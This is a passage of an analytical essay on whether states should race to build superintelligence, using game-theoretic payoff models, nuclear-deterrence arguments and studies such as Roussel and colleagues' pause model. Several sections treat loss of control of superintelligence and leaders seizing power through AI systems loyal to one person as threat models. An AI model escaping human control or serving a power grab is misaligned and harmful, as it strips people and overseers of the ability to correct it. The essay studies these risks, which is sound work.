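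Putting survival first could even stop a state from racing against a rival that is already racing. Lieshout mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A sensible driver swerves even though the other may not, because a collision is worse than humiliation. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, by contrast, being left behind (0) is worse than racing together (1). But they acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, and that their numbers leave this possibility out. If including it pushed the payoff from racing together below 0, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

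### Subjugation as a kind of death

Realists can reply that a government that puts survival first might fear conquest as much as extinction. In Mearsheimer's account of Waltz, survival means that states guard their sovereignty, which a country can lose even if all its citizens live.

Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to answer Sears. They describe a state that counts both extinction and being at an adversary's "total mercy" as worst cases. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. Because the United States counts these outcomes as equally bad, it would take the smaller risk and go ahead despite the danger to humanity, even though it puts survival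 first.

The example shows that Sears's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but the example relies heavily on treating extinction and subjugation as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it built. The 20 per cent risk from holding back then divides into a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of subjugation. If subjugation counts as 1 and extinction as 3, the expected harm is 10 × 3 = 30 from building the system and 2 × 3 + 18 = 24 from holding back, so the United States should hold back. The same is true whenever extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as subjugation, so even a government that regards subjugation as terrible could decide not to build.

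People have disagreed about this comparison since the first nuclear weapons. According to Katzke and Futerman, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" by setting fire to the atmosphere in the first atomic test. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the original example, a k of 1 is enough for a state to tolerate such a risk.

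Leaders may weigh subjugation and extinction differently from the people they govern. If a ruling party expects defeat to end its rule, and its leaders expect to be imprisoned or killed, subjugation may be almost as bad for them personally as extinction. For most citizens the difference is much larger, partly because subjugation, unlike extinction, may end. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing up Poland in 1795, and Poland regained independence in 1918. But the comparison with Poland may be too optimistic for a world with superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and Rendall and colleagues consider the fear reasonable.

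Even a government that equates subjugation with death doesn't necessarily want to start a race, because it has a strong reason to avoid any contest it might lose. If the payoff from a safe loss is changed from 2 to −20, it already includes the fear of the rival, so k is set to 0 to avoid counting that fear twice. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, even with no risk of catastrophe, which is less than the 6 from joint restraint.

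If its rival is already racing, however, a government that fears subjugation finds it very hard to hold back. Suppose that a race by the rival alone carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government that values a safe loss at 2 joins the race only if the total risk stays below 18 per cent, while one that values it at −20 joins as long as the total risk stays below 64 per cent. Fear of subjugation in this form makes restraint more attractive when a government trusts its rival, and racing much more attractive when it doesn't.

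### When one side would lose more

The relative term disappears only if the two losses are exactly equal. Extinction would make them equal, but a lesser disaster might not. A runaway system might do the most damage in the country where it was running, or in the country that relied more on computers to run its hospitals and power grids.

Return to the original payoffs and change one number, so that a catastrophe still costs the racer 20 but costs its rival only 10. The racer now suffers the loss and also falls behind by 10, so the catastrophe is worth −20 − 10k to it. The highest risk it accepts becomes

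p = (2.4 + 4.8k) / (28.4 + 14.8k)

The highest risk the racer accepts is still 8.5 per cent when k is 0. It is 17 per cent instead of 22 when k is 1, and 26 per cent instead of 50 when k is 5. However large k becomes, the racer never accepts more than about 32 per cent. A concern for relative gains now gives it a reason for caution, because an accident would put its rival in the lead.

If the catastrophe costs the rival 30 instead, the racer ends up 10 ahead. When k is 1, it accepts a risk of 31 per cent. When k is above 2.6, it prefers the catastrophe to joint restraint, so no level of risk will stop it from racing.

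Unequal losses also overturn the result for evenly matched racers. If a catastrophe costs one state 20 and the other 10, the state that loses 10 values the catastrophe at −10 + 10k. When k is above 1.6, that value is more than 6, so the state would rather race than have both hold back, and a higher risk of catastrophe would make racing more attractive to it.

Few governments would say that they think this way about millions of deaths, and a k that high may never occur for losses of this size. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence. This is convincing if the system could escape across borders, but less convincing for a smaller accident that a government expects to stay inside its rival's borders and set back its rival's AI programme. Two governments might agree about the danger of extinction and still disagree about smaller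 accidents, because each expects the other to suffer most of the damage.

### A small chance of everything against a likely loss of rank

The calculations assume that a government can put numbers on both fears and multiply. For extinction, this is difficult for several reasons.

The size of the loss depends partly on values. Some people count only the citizens now alive, while others include all the generations that would never be born. Raising the catastrophe's assumed loss from 20 to 200 cuts the accepted risk at a k of 0 from 8.5 to 1.2 per cent, and governments have no past event they can use to decide which number is better. They can estimate a loss of rank more easily because they have long experience of losing markets, allies and wars.

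The probability of disaster is no easier to settle. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control. In the example, a government with a k of 0 would race alone at a risk of 5 per cent but hold back at 10, so experts disagree by enough to reverse its decision. These forecasts also concern AI in general, whereas the government needs to know how much risk its own decision to race would add.

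A state that always put survival first would not need exact numbers, but this rule is hard to follow. The state would have to give up any amount of influence to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. It also couldn't use the rule to choose between two options that both carry some risk of extinction, as they do when a rival is racing. It could choose the option with the smaller chance of extinction, but then it would need the probabilities again.

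How officials see the starting point may also affect the choice. Lieshout notes that states are generally cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they stand to lose. Officials who think of joint restraint as something they already have may see racing as a reckless bet. If they instead believe their country is about to fall behind, they may see racing as the only way to avoid a certain loss, and accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Lieshout also assumes that states value distant payoffs less than near ones. A government that expects its rival to pull ahead next year and fears a loss of control ten years from now would give the second danger less weight just because it is further away.

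Officials can also observe a rival's progress, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control. The same skepticism should also make them doubt that superintelligence could give a rival a decisive advantage. A government that believes in the advantage but dismisses the danger is being selective, since both depend on AI becoming powerful enough to overcome a major state.

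## How much would a state lose if its rival controlled powerful AI first?

The risk a state will accept to avoid losing an AI race depends heavily on how bad it expects losing to be. That depends on what a rival could do if it alone controlled powerful AI.

### The case for a near-total loss

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that the loss would be close to total in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument starts with an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, who could then work on weapons and factories.

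Many experts share part of this expectation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

A short lead would matter more if AI research sped up. If research became ten times faster, a country three months behind would be missing what now takes two and a half years to do. The leader might also use its better AI to speed up its research more than its rival could, so the gap could keep growing. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion were rapid, and that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

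His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition led by the United States had weapons that he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided result.

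Unlike Iraq, both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the argument also requires that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner considers this likely. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

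*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most contests, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but they would still have a working nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise that deterrent too, and its rivals would be at its mercy. The paper compares a state in this position with the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

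They warn that officials who believe the stakes are this high could follow "Better dead than Red" reasoning and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If officials overestimated the harm from defeat, they would be taking that risk to prevent a much smaller loss than they expected.

Their proposed remedy is deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state would spy on the other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that looked like a bid for dominance, through covert interference, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Since each would expect its own bid to fail, neither would make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want states to communicate clearly how they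 would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that deterrence might gain time but probably wouldn't last. They argue that AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one data centre, and that stronger defences against hackers might leave missiles as the only credible threat.

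Aschenbrenner prefers that the United States stay well ahead. He takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and argues that a country with a two-year lead could give up six months of it to make its systems safer, which would be impossible with a two-month lead. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that understood the danger would also see how much they could gain by winning, and either could break out of the treaty quickly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, similar ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials came to believe that AI as capable as people would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

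### Would a nuclear deterrent still work?

James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A state used to have to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear weapons doesn't. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't helped it make North Korea disarm.

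To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. The defender could make this harder by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or moving its submarines into large lakes, where the ships that hunt them couldn't follow. Fearon points out that even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived some other way. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon,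 a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

A believer in superintelligence can always answer that it would find a way around each countermeasure. Fearon calls this argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If we may assume that an AI has any ability physics allows, no policy will protect anyone. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems then.

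The weakest point in Fearon's case is timing. A countermeasure works only if the defender has it ready, and a government might not discover that its submarines could be detected until its rival had prepared an attack. But the attacker faces delays too, because, as Fearon notes, even a brilliant design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. The defender also has the easier job, because the attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons to prevent a few from surviving. This asymmetry is the most persuasive part of his argument, and faster research doesn't obviously remove it.

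Fearon's conclusion applies only to the conquest of nuclear states. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces in the region. Taiwan could then lose its independence, while the United States would lose influence and perhaps many lives but remain independent. Taiwan's government therefore has reason to think it has much more at stake than the United States does.

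### How cheap would force have to become?

In Powell's model, a rival's gains are dangerous when it can use force without losing much, and much less dangerous otherwise. Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree mainly about how much a state would lose by attacking a nuclear power, so the model gives a way to compare their views.

In an example with invented numbers, two nuclear states each hold half of something worth 100. One acquires AI good enough to win any conventional war, so an attack would gain it the other 50. If any of the victim's nuclear weapons survive, the attacker loses 1,000 to retaliation.

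| Chance that a first strike destroys every weapon | Attacker's expected loss from retaliation | Attacker's gain | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50 | No |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | No |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | No |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | Yes |

The attack is worthwhile only if the first strike has more than a 95 per cent chance of complete success. A rival could therefore improve its weapons for years without being able to take anything vital, and then a small improvement would put everything at risk. A nuclear state that came second in an AI race might lose rather little or nearly everything, depending on whether the winner crosses this threshold.

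The threshold also depends on how much the attacker values winning. If permanent world domination is worth 500 to it instead of 50, an attack is worthwhile once the chance of success passes 50 per cent. But the attacker has to know that chance, and a leader who can't tell 90 per cent from 99 would be reckless to attack. Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate the chance reliably for an operation that nobody can test.

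The same uncertainty can frighten the defender. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI affects stability, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may attack its rival's AI projects or keep its own missiles ready for immediate launch. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power so differently that each expects to win a war.

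Even an overwhelming military advantage might not give the winner what it wants. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. This is clearly true of Vietnam and Afghanistan. In Iraq, the United States permanently removed Saddam Hussein but could not control what followed. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors from industrial societies with Stone Age tools. Those societies could easily take the island by force, but they have little reason to and would find the deaths unacceptable. A dictatorship with superintelligence might have fewer scruples, so the example is less reassuring if the winner is a dictatorship.

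### Leads that shrink

A decisive advantage also requires that the winner stay far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with hypothetical numbered levels of AI progress. An AI at level 30 might give its owner control over rivals at level 15, but perhaps not over rivals at level 29. In that case, a country would need a wide lead to dominate, and its rivals could narrow that lead in several ways.

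A rival could steal an AI system by copying its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only level five could defeat a top-priority operation by a capable state. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival can also use *distillation*, training its own system on the answers of a better one, without breaking in.

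Aschenbrenner agrees that China could easily steal American secrets, but concludes that the companies should improve their security so that the United States keeps its lead. He warns that China could overtake the United States by stealing its secrets and then taking fewer precautions. If security stays poor, though, neither country can expect to be the only one with superintelligence for long, so losing the race by a few months matters less.

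Adoption also takes time. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that the US military can take more than a year to certify a new AI model for secret work. It reportedly planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from over a year to two or three months by spring 2026. If both figures are right, a Chinese model could match an American one long before American forces were using it. Cyberweapons might be an exception, since they need no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, before any wider deployment.

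Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also doubts that either side will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, he expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies would keep leading in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies might do better at spreading cheaper systems worldwide and putting AI into machines and factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre (2025) counted at least five separate races between the two countries, including races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations. A state could therefore lose one of these races and still win another.

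Kahl reports that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. If progress stays gradual, China may be able to make up for this with cheaper models and better factories. But if computers can do the work of AI researchers, American companies could run about seven times as many automated researchers as Chinese companies. Kahl's forecast is therefore most convincing if there is no intelligence explosion, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner least.

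### The case against racing, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the argument for racing into four premises and show what follows if any of them is false. They criticize the claim that a state should race out of self-interest, which needs less support than the claim that its victory would be good for the world.

Racing assumes that someone can build AGI soon. They accept this, and nothing in their case depends on slow progress.

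The case for racing also assumes that a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive advantage. Critics argue that leads may be too short for this, and that a state can use AI to dominate others only if it keeps control of the AI. An intelligence explosion would make a big lead more likely but would also make the AI harder to control, so the leading government would be less likely to benefit. The critics think a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing suppose, though they don't claim to have shown that it is impossible.

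A third assumption is that a country's security depends heavily on who gains the advantage in AI. Critics of this assumption grant that a hostile state with powerful AI would be a grave threat. But they doubt that winning would make a country safe, because a faction at home might misuse the AI, a desperate loser might start a war, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody was in charge. Technical work on alignment would not solve these problems. Laws and treaties might help, but they take time to write.

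Finally, the case for racing depends on the rival already racing or being about to start. They answered in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many companies published their models' weights. A government that raced because it expected its rival to do so might cause the race it feared. Rendall and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The premise may look stronger to officials in Beijing, who can read American promises to win and see how much American companies are spending.

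Supporters of racing often add that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. This is a good answer as long as people do most of the safety research. If AI systems do most of it, a more advanced generation might achieve as much in half the time, depending on how much of its work companies devote to safety.

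After their replies, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state and racing alone only 3, partly because an agreement could protect both from each other's dominance. Aschenbrenner would dispute the 5, since he expects any agreement to collapse just when it mattered. The two sides of this debate disagree about both the size of the stake and whether promises would hold. If promises can't hold, doubts about a decisive advantage still weaken the case for racing, but a government that fears being left behind has fewer alternatives to it.

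### What progress in 2026 changes

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman observe in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people who argue about AI strategy often start from different hidden assumptions. These include assumptions about whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is trying to reach the frontier first or to spread AI through its economy.

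Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that AI would speed up AI research now has more support. By late 2026, Rendall and colleagues were describing AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering and suggesting that the early stages of an intelligence explosion might already be visible. There is now less reason to dismiss the positional stake on the grounds that superintelligence is remote.

The evidence on copying is more mixed. If an early lead in AI research automatically grew, China should have fallen further behind as AI took over more of the engineering, but Graylin's estimate suggests that it caught up. But the estimate compares released models, so it would miss a stronger system that a company kept for its own research. Graylin also argues that advantages in hacking are short-lived. Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention for its cybersecurity skills in spring 2026, and soon afterwards OpenAI's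 publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well in new tests. Both companies are American, so the episode shows how quickly a competitor with similar resources can catch up. A Chinese company with fewer chips might take longer.

Such progress in hacking makes subnuclear dominance easier to imagine. A country that found serious flaws in its rival's power grid or banks a few months before the rival could repair them might do great damage. It would still have to fear retaliation, including nuclear retaliation if the damage was bad enough. The same AI can also help the defender find and repair flaws, so the outcome depends largely on who uses it first and how quickly the defender makes repairs.

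There is much less evidence on whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. Progress in software is weak evidence of whether a country could track every submarine, because tracking depends on sensors in the ocean and on how sound travels through water. More relevant signs would be a navy losing confidence that its submarines could hide, or missile defences stopping large salvos that included decoys. A government could watch for these signs and respond well before its deterrent failed, as Russia did with Poseidon.

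Developments in 2026 make it more likely that someone will build AI powerful enough to upset the military balance, but they are weaker evidence that one country will have it alone for long enough to use it. A near-total loss requires both. That loss is still a real possibility that a government should plan for, but it is a poor default assumption for a state with a secure nuclear deterrent.

### Who wins matters as well as by how much

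If France or Japan took a long lead in AI, the United States would be as far behind as if China had the same lead, but few Americans would be as alarmed. Washington's fear depends partly on what kind of government would hold the power, which Grieco's formula can represent only by using a higher k for some rivals than for others.

Aschenbrenner fears lasting dictatorship because superintelligence could remove the checks on a ruler. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and on subjects who might rebel. A ruler with superintelligence could replace the soldiers and police with obedient machines and use AI to watch every citizen for disloyalty. A coup or revolution might then be impossible. Aschenbrenner wants societies to remain able to discover and correct their mistakes, which they can't do if one party's views become impossible to challenge. He says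 his objection doesn't rest on the superiority of Western values.

American nuclear weapons can discourage China from invading, but they can't prevent its government from using AI against people in China. Even if the United States reached superintelligence six months before China, the Chinese government could still build its surveillance state unless Washington used those six months to stop it, by force if necessary. The fear of permanent dictatorship is therefore a strong reason for Americans to race only if China's system would spread across borders, or if the United States were prepared to use its lead to prevent such a dictatorship in China.

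The second possibility would alarm Chinese leaders. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead and then use military power to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could see this as a plan for the foreign domination they most want to avoid. Even if they didn't consider democracy a form of tyranny, they could conclude that an American monopoly would threaten their rule and their country's independence.

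A monopoly could also endanger the people of the country that won it. Fearon argues that if AI could confer godlike power, racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it. He cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a head of state or the head of an AI company might seize power using AI systems loyal to one person. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd in a democracy too, and replacing them with machines could remove that protection as easily in the United States as in China.

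Private companies complicate the danger because they build the most advanced systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States has no stable balance between AI companies and the state. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons that came to a head in early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though its Claude model was supporting military operations in Iran. People may reasonably disagree about which side should have prevailed, but officials and a company were bargaining over the limits on military use of the technology. A country close to a monopoly on superintelligence would need limits that neither could set aside.

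This reply doesn't show that an American monopoly would be as bad as a Chinese one. The United States has contested elections, independent courts and a press that can criticise the government, which should lower the risk of tyranny even if they don't remove it. But an American monopoly could still be riskier than a balance of power. Suppose the chance of lasting tyranny were 80 per cent under a Chinese monopoly, 20 per cent under an American one and 10 per cent if both countries had powerful AI and neither could dominate. An American who feared tyranny above all would much prefer winning to losing, since it would cut the risk by 60 percentage points, but would prefer a balance to either monopoly. That person would oppose a race for dominance if the United States could prevent a Chinese monopoly without one.

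## How bad must loss of control be before restraint serves a state's interest?

Even a government that expects a heavy loss if its rival wins may do better to hold back, provided it considers loss of control bad enough. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model that quantifies this threshold, in response to the objection that a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless because each state would gain by breaking it.

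### The model

In this model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. One of them then builds superintelligence first, and its precautions determine the risk of losing control. The winner keeps control for certain if it paused, but if it raced, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states. The 15 per cent is a judgement, between the 5 per cent that experts typically give for extinction and the 31 per cent that an older survey found for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

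"Pausing" here means taking every precaution and moving more slowly, which is closer to a careful programme than to a ban. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence.

The results depend on four quantities.

- The *winner's advantage* (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
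- The *cost of loss of control* (C) is how bad a catastrophe is, on the same scale. Each state gets −C, whichever of them caused it.
- The *capability gap* is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research progress and economic size.
- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

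where s is the chance that its own system would stay under control and r is the chance that its rival's would. Each of these is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ))

where e is about 2.718. Two equal states therefore win half the time each. Racing against a rival that pauses works like an extra 0.15 of capability, so a state can make up for weakness with haste.

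Setting the payoffs from racing and pausing equal gives two thresholds for C. Let L be the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races, the state does better to pause alone when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

### Two equal states

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. A state that races against a paused rival finishes first 82 per cent of the time. It wins safely 69.5 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe 12.26 per cent of the time. Compared with pausing, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of a safe win and 12.26 points to the chance of catastrophe, so the state is worse off racing once C exceeds about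 1.6.

Now suppose the rival is racing. A state that races too has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it pauses instead, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.26 per cent, because the reckless rival usually finishes first. Pausing would lower the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74, so the state pauses alone only if C exceeds about 8.9.

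| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of finishing first by racing alone | State matches a pause if C exceeds | State pauses alone if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between its two thresholds, a state will do whatever it expects its rival to do.

These numbers are easier to interpret when defeat and catastrophe are both measured as losses from a safe win. At W = 1, defeat is a loss of 1 and catastrophe is a loss of 1 + C, so at the first threshold catastrophe is 2.6 times as bad as defeat. At W = 0.7, the losses at that threshold are 0.7 and 1.8, and the ratio is again 2.6. At the second threshold, the ratio is 9.9 for both values of W. So with equal states and σ at 0.1, a government should match its rival's pause if it considers loss of control about three times as bad as the rival's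 victory, and should pause alone if it considers it ten times as bad. Arguments about how much a loser would suffer matter because they change this ratio. A high k also changes it, by making defeat look worse relative to catastrophe.

Doubling σ lowers the two ratios to 1.8 and 3.2. In the formula, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but their formula assumes that someone always does. When luck matters more, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by less, and a state that pauses alone gives up less. If σ were close to zero, even slightly more haste would guarantee victory over an equal rival, and no value of C would make a state pause alone.

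### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, both racing and both pausing are stable, because each state wants to match the other. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The ranges of C below come from applying their thresholds to three sizes of gap, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

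| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Only one state has to be willing to pause alone for both to pause. With a gap of 0.1 and a C of 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would race if the frontrunner raced, but it can count on the frontrunner to pause, so it pauses too. A moderate lead can therefore make restraint easier to start than between equals, who might stay stuck in a race at the same C.

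With a larger lead, the frontrunner's restraint can tempt the laggard to race. At a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time if it also pauses and 38 per cent if it races, and for the laggard this extra chance of winning outweighs the added danger. The frontrunner still wins the other 62 per cent of the time, and it keeps pausing because racing as well would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 15 per cent. At this gap, the laggard takes the risk and also has less to lose from recklessness than the frontrunner.

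*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little support for the idea that laggards take more risks. In the experiment, 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. In each round a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the experimenters' prediction, players made no fewer unsafe moves when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to move unsafely, but this came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The evidence was much clearer that players moved unsafely after their opponent had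 done so. This resembles the matching behaviour in *Trust*, but the experiment did not test a shared loss, because the risk fell only on the player who took it.

### If the states can change their minds

The two states in the model choose only once, whereas real governments revise their AI policies every few months. Roussel and colleagues expect that if states could choose repeatedly, a state would pause until it had more to gain from overtaking its rival than from further safety work.

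*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game in which two companies can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and both companies are in danger whenever the more advanced system is ahead of that research. A disaster ends the profits of both. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, racing by both is stable, but so is keeping pace with safety research, as in *Trust*. If the danger is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

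The boundaries depend on how fast safety research advances. In the simplest version, where the danger is constant once capability passes the safe level, they are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of AI development, α is how fast a company's profit grows as it makes progress, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival makes progress. With α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half that maximum speed. At nine-tenths of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable, because faster safety research shortens the time each company has to wait.

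The same pattern of thresholds therefore appears when players can respond to each other, which makes the single decision one of the less worrying simplifications. But it hides a problem of timing. If the leader's system is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. Restraint has to begin before the danger gets too large. When companies hide new systems for some time before releasing them, a cheat can also build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. In part of the middle range, restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh study companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

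### If a pause is not perfectly safe

A pause carries no risk in the Roussel model, which makes restraint look better than it probably is. If a winner that paused still had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and racing gave the same boost as before, the threshold for matching a pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 for two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

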